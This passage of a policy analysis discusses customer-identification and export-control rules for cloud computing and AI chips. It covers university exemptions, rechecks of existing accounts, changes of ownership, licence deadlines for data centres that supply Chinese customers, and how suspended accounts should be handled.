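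Research-security rules are mostly based on affiliation. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars participants in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from federal research awards, and a 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, calls for research-security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. Since April 2025 the National Institutes of Health has denied institutions in six countries, including China and Russia, access to its controlled data. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Boston can still apply for access through an American employer. Britain's rules are based more directly on nationality. Many foreign researchers need a clearance certificate to work in sensitive subjects, though Americans, EU citizens and some others do not.

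The November 2026 chip rule is closer to the American research-security approach. It depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, so an American or British university does not become a covered customer by enrolling Chinese students. Joint campuses are harder to classify. Duke Kunshan University, a partnership between Duke and Wuhan University, has its campus near Shanghai, so the rule would probably cover it even when Duke professors do the teaching.

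Overseas research centres may also have to add up their collaborators' use. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP would be about 14% of its computing power. Chinese institutions are unlikely to use that much through joint projects. A supplier of the next such machine would still want to know how much they use, and the centre could answer from its project records if these include each collaborator's home institution.

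### What universities have said

No major university association seems to have published a comment on the 2024 identification proposal. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who supported the proposal, work at Georgetown but did not discuss campus users. They warned that American reports on foreign customers' AI training could alienate allies and push developers towards non-American clouds. A European university laboratory could also choose a non-American cloud.

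The Affiliates Rule of 2025 made exporters trace their partners' owners. COGR, AAU and APLU (2025), three associations whose members include most large American research universities, accepted its aim of stopping evasion through complex ownership, but objected that the government had not given universities the tools to comply. Universities had relied on checking names against the government's Consolidated Screening List, and that was no longer enough.

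The associations objected that the rule did not define adequate due diligence or require the bureau to publish its decisions about particular companies, so each university would have to investigate the same partners separately. If each of COGR's 225 members spent $500, the low end of the banks' range, to investigate one shared partner, the total would be $112,500. A public database would reduce that to one investigation. The associations also expected universities to turn down worthwhile collaborations when they could not determine who owned a partner, because honest mistakes could bring penalties. They did not count lost projects, and the rule had been in force for only a month.

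They asked for objective standards, published decisions, protection for institutions that follow the standards in good faith, and relief for existing collaborations, but not for a blanket academic exemption. The same requests would suit a cloud identification rule.

University associations also often worry about definitions. The Association of University Export Control Officers (AUECO) objected when the bureau proposed a category of security-related users that mentioned "analytic and data centers", because many universities run such centres. It feared that broad wording in a different proposal would discourage routine activities alongside research, such as posting specimens or taking a laptop on a trip. EDUCAUSE (2025), which represents university technology staff, and four other associations warned that new contracting rules could impose needless security requirements on fundamental research.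 The associations sometimes welcome export rules, and COGR (2024) commended the bureau for harmonising some of them.

### Whether to exempt universities

The case for an exemption is that universities already know most of their users, so a second check would mainly collect the same identity documents again. University projects are also usually small, and much of the research is published. Universities would have to pay for compliance from the same overhead budgets that fund laboratories, and university associations expect the smallest institutions to suffer most. Foreign students may avoid work that requires them to prove their identity again, even if the rule isn't aimed at them.

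But attackers already want university logins for the computing behind them, and an exemption would give them another reason to buy one. Universities are also hard to define in a rule. A worldwide academic exemption would have covered at least five of the 11 Chinese organizations in the Reuters review, including Shenzhen University. An exemption limited to American institutions would avoid that, but it would still cover guest accounts, which universities check least. A professor's start-up could also keep using the laboratory's account after becoming a business.

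Some academic projects also reserve thousands of chips for months, so the argument that universities do little computing doesn't apply to them. These projects are few, and they have already been through a review that names the project leader and describes the work, so sending the same details to a provider would take minutes.

Audited vouching is therefore better than either a full exemption or a passport check for every student. The 2024 proposal would have allowed it, because the Commerce Secretary could have exempted a "specific type of Account" whose holders followed good security practices. Accounts at universities that met a published login standard, including guest accounts, could have qualified. The duty to report foreigners who train large AI models would still have applied, so a university could not have used the exemption to hide a collaborator's very large training run.

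## Existing accounts and changes of control

Cloud providers do not routinely recheck companies that signed up years ago. A rule requiring providers to identify their customers therefore also has to specify whether it covers existing accounts and what should prompt a provider to check a customer again.

The startup in example (f) has had its account for five years and now belongs to a foreign group. If the group bought the startup's shares, the account holder is still the same legal entity, with the same name, contract and certificate of incorporation, so nothing in the provider's files changes. If the group bought only the startup's assets, the provider would normally learn of the sale, because the group would have to ask it to transfer the contract, or at least tell it about the transfer.

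### Accounts opened before the rule

American banks mostly did not have to go back and check old accounts. The 2003 rule on identifying customers exempted existing customers if the bank reasonably believed it knew who they were. The 2018 duty to ask companies who owns them also applied only to new accounts, and banks need to ask older customers only when ordinary monitoring gives them a reason. A cloud provider that has held nothing but an email address and a card number since 2019 can hardly claim to know the customer. Exempting old accounts would also make them more valuable to criminals, who already buy verified accounts.

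The Bureau of Industry and Security included existing accounts in its 2024 proposal. The commentary covers "existing and prospective customers" and gives providers a year from the final rule to comply. The draft regulation's detailed steps don't fit accounts that are already open, because they concern "potential" customers and come before the provider opens an account. But the draft also requires procedures for verifying "each foreign customer" and a yearly report on accounts that remain unverified, so it probably covers existing accounts too.

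The bureau's cost estimate leaves out this backlog because it counts only new accounts. At the bureau's 20 minutes per account, the provider mentioned earlier would need 100,000 hours to check its 300,000 foreign accounts. That is about 50 full-time staff for a year, at a cost of $11.7 million. Starting with the largest rentals would make sense, since a year is short and most small accounts pose little risk.

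Some customers will not respond. When the Philippines made owners of existing SIM cards register them, about a third of the country's 168 million cards were still unregistered at the deadline. Many were probably spares that nobody used, and cloud providers also have many unused accounts.

An idle account can still be useful to an attacker because it has a clean history. The bureau asked whether providers should identify a foreign person again when that person logs in after more than two years of inactivity. They probably should, because the proposal would have let providers discard a customer's records two years after the last login, leaving nothing to compare the returning user with. The check would do little harm, since businesses don't depend on accounts that have been idle for two years.

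### When a domestic account becomes foreign

According to the 2024 commentary, a US person's account comes into scope when somebody adds a foreign beneficial owner or resells part of the account to a foreigner. The draft regulation would have required customers to tell their provider about new owners, and providers to recheck customers' information periodically, at no fixed interval.

The draft has a flaw that affects the startup directly. Once a provider verifies that a customer and all its owners are US persons, the account "will not be subject to any other regulation" in that part of the rules. Read literally, this removes the duty to report new owners and the periodic recheck, the two requirements that would reveal a foreign buyer. The commentary suggests that both still apply, and a final rule could have fixed this in one sentence.

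The proposal also defines beneficial owners as individuals. If thousands of investors own the foreign group and the startup's American chief executive stays on, the startup could argue that it has no new foreign beneficial owner. The argument is weak, because the group's chief executive probably has substantial control, but a trigger based on a change of parent company would avoid the dispute.

Neither event occurs when an individual customer moves to another country. For example, an Indian engineer who opens an account in Seattle and later returns to Bangalore has not added an owner or resold anything.

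### The 90-day deadline for data centres

Under the November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires any data centre that was already supplying significant compute to covered companies, mainly Chinese ones, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Data centres that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

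The data centre has to obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it. Under a 1995 executive order, the government has up to 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president, and some delays don't count towards that limit. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore still be waiting at the deadline. Public comments close on 19 January, 29 days before the deadline, so operators can't count on the rule being changed in time.

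An operator without a licence can keep some of its business with Chinese customers. The duty begins above 12,000,000 TPP, so a data centre renting 800 H100 chips to covered companies could continue by cutting the number to 750.

Lawyers dispute the status of the earlier rentals, which began while the bureau held that cloud computing fell outside the export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about these deployments "significant but contestable".

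The operators' best argument is probably that licences apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and chips that have sat in Johor since 2024, serving the same customer, undergo none of these. The bureau could reply that it is only deciding who may buy American chips in future, not punishing anyone for past rentals. The threat of being refused future chips matters much more to an operator that wants to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

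Morrison Foerster also notes that the deadline interacts with the exception for commercial recommender systems. The bureau mentions the exception immediately after the deadline, which suggests that a data centre whose Chinese customers run only these systems can ignore the deadline.

The 90 days apply only to supply that began before the rule. A later change of use needs a licence straight away, and the sale of a customer could cause that change without any action by the data centre. Suppose a Singapore game studio rents 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia, and a Shanghai company buys the studio. The data centre now supplies 15.8 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. An operator that honestly hasn't heard of the sale may lack the "knowledge" that export rules usually require, but requiring customers to report any sale of their company would be safer.

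### Intervals, events and continuous monitoring

Banks have long reviewed risky customers about once a year and others every three to five years. From July 2027, the EU's money-laundering regulation will require customer information to be updated at least once a year for high-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. The US Treasury decided against a fixed schedule when it wrote its ownership rule in 2016.

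If a company is equally likely to change hands on any day, the provider will learn of the sale after half an interval on average. Suppose 1% of a provider's 100,000 company accounts change hands each year. The number with an owner the provider doesn't know about, at any given time, is:

1,000 sales a year × half the interval in years

That is 500 accounts with yearly reviews and 2,500 with reviews every five years. At $36 a review, the top of the range implied by the Treasury's 2016 estimate, yearly reviews cost $3.6 million a year and reviews every five years cost $720,000 a year. Both figures assume that customers answer honestly.

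Checking after particular events can be much faster. The most useful event is the sale of the company, but the provider usually has to rely on the customer to report it. The provider can see new payment details, a new administrator or a jump in usage, but these are common. If 20% of 100,000 companies change their payment details in a year, 30% add an administrator and 5% sharply increase their usage, the provider could face 55,000 checks to find 1,000 sales. A full check makes sense after a reported sale or a large jump in usage. For new payment details or a new administrator, one automated question about whether the company has changed hands is enough.

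Continuous monitoring means using software to check payments, logins, company registers and news every day. Banks monitor transactions this way and get a lot of false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The 4% figure probably understates the reports' value, because the institute wanted lighter rules and police can use a report without contacting the bank.

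Monitoring can detect a change of ownership only if the registers it draws on record owners. Britain's public register should show a new majority owner within weeks. Delaware publishes no list of shareholders, so software monitoring the startup's state records would not detect the change.

### The startup after its sale

Suppose the startup's history runs as follows:

- **1 June 2021:** It opens its account, and the provider verifies that it is American.
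- **1 June 2026:** A review finds that the founders still own it.
- **1 September 2026:** The foreign group buys all the shares.
- **15 September 2026:** One of the group's engineers becomes an administrator and logs in from abroad.
- **1 November 2026:** The group starts paying the bill.
- **20 November 2026:** Usage rises from 10 AI chips to 800.

The table shows when each trigger would start a second check, assuming an analyst takes five days to reach an alert from continuous monitoring.

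| Trigger | Second check starts | Days of unseen access |
|---|---|---|
| Startup reports the sale within ten days | 11 September 2026 | 10 |
| New administrator | 15 September 2026 | 14 |
| Continuous monitoring of logins | 20 September 2026 | 19 |
| New payer | 1 November 2026 | 61 |
| Jump in usage | 20 November 2026 | 80 |
| Yearly review | 1 June 2027 | 273 |
| Five-yearly review | 1 June 2031 | 1,734 |

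A buyer who wants to stay hidden can keep the startup's administrator and payment card and give instructions by phone. The provider then sees no sign of the change until usage jumps. If the buyer is content with 10 chips, the provider will ask who controls the account only at a scheduled review, when the startup can lie.

The delay matters more for some dangers than for others. Between the jump in usage and the yearly review, the group could run 800 chips for 193 days, or 3.7 million chip-hours, worth $7.4 million at $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the figure SB 1047's author gave for the largest models of 2024. A usage trigger would prevent nearly all of that, even though the provider had gone 80 days without knowing who owned the account. It would not stop a buyer who wanted a respectable old account for sending phishing emails.

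Under the chip rule, if the 800 chips were in Malaysia and the group had its headquarters in Shanghai, the data centre would pass the 12,000,000 TPP limit on 20 November, one day after the rule took effect. It would need a licence immediately, with no 90-day period to get one. If the chips were in Virginia, the data centre would apparently not need a licence under this rule.

For large customers, the best arrangement is probably a contractual duty to report a sale, a check at any large jump in usage and a yearly review. For small customers, an automated question after a change of payer or administrator costs little, whereas a full review would cost more than the provider earns from many of them.

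### When the second check fails

Suspending an existing customer can do more harm than rejecting a new applicant, who can go elsewhere. The customer may have its website, payroll and five years of records on the provider's machines. It may also fail an identity check only because a document has expired or the request went to an employee who has left. If 2% of 100,000 honest companies missed a yearly deadline, automatic suspension would cut off 2,000 businesses, twice as many as changed hands.

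Losing a cloud account can cause severe damage. In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because staff had left a setting blank when they created it. More than 600,000 members could not use their accounts for about a week, and the fund recovered partly because it kept backups with another provider. The deletion did not involve an identity check, but a small company wrongly removed after such a check might not have backups elsewhere.

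The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal left most of this to providers. It set no minimum notice, no period for retrieving data and no appeal to anyone outside the company. Providers would also have had to describe how they would keep foreign customers who failed verification from opening new accounts. Blocking new accounts makes sense for an attacker, but it could lock out an honest customer over a paperwork problem.

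A provider can escalate gradually, starting by writing to several contacts, because the only administrator may have left or may be the intruder. After two weeks without an answer, it could block new machines but leave existing ones running, which would hold the startup at 10 chips. After 30 days, it could suspend the account. It should skip the earlier steps when it sees an attack in progress, since 30 days' notice would give the attacker time to continue.

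A provider that suspends an account should not delete the customer's data. Amazon's standard contract lets customers retrieve their data for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but not after Amazon terminates for cause, and a provider might treat a failed check as cause. The EU's Data Act guarantees at least 30 days for customers who choose to switch providers. After a failed check, the provider may not know who is asking for the data. If a thief has taken over the account, releasing the files would give them to the thief, so the provider should keep them until someone proves a right to them. In an export-control case, the files may include a model trained on the restricted chips, and the provider may need the government's permission to release it.

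Appeals matter because the courts offer little help. Cloud contracts typically cap the provider's liability at the last 12 months' fees, which is $60 for a customer paying $5 a month. British bank customers have more protection. Banks must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing a payment account opened since late April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. A cloud rule could require a reason too, and a decision on the appeal within a few days by someone not involved in the suspension. It would also have to protect a provider that keeps a restricted account running during the appeal, because otherwise the provider risks a penalty by waiting and almost nothing by closing the account.
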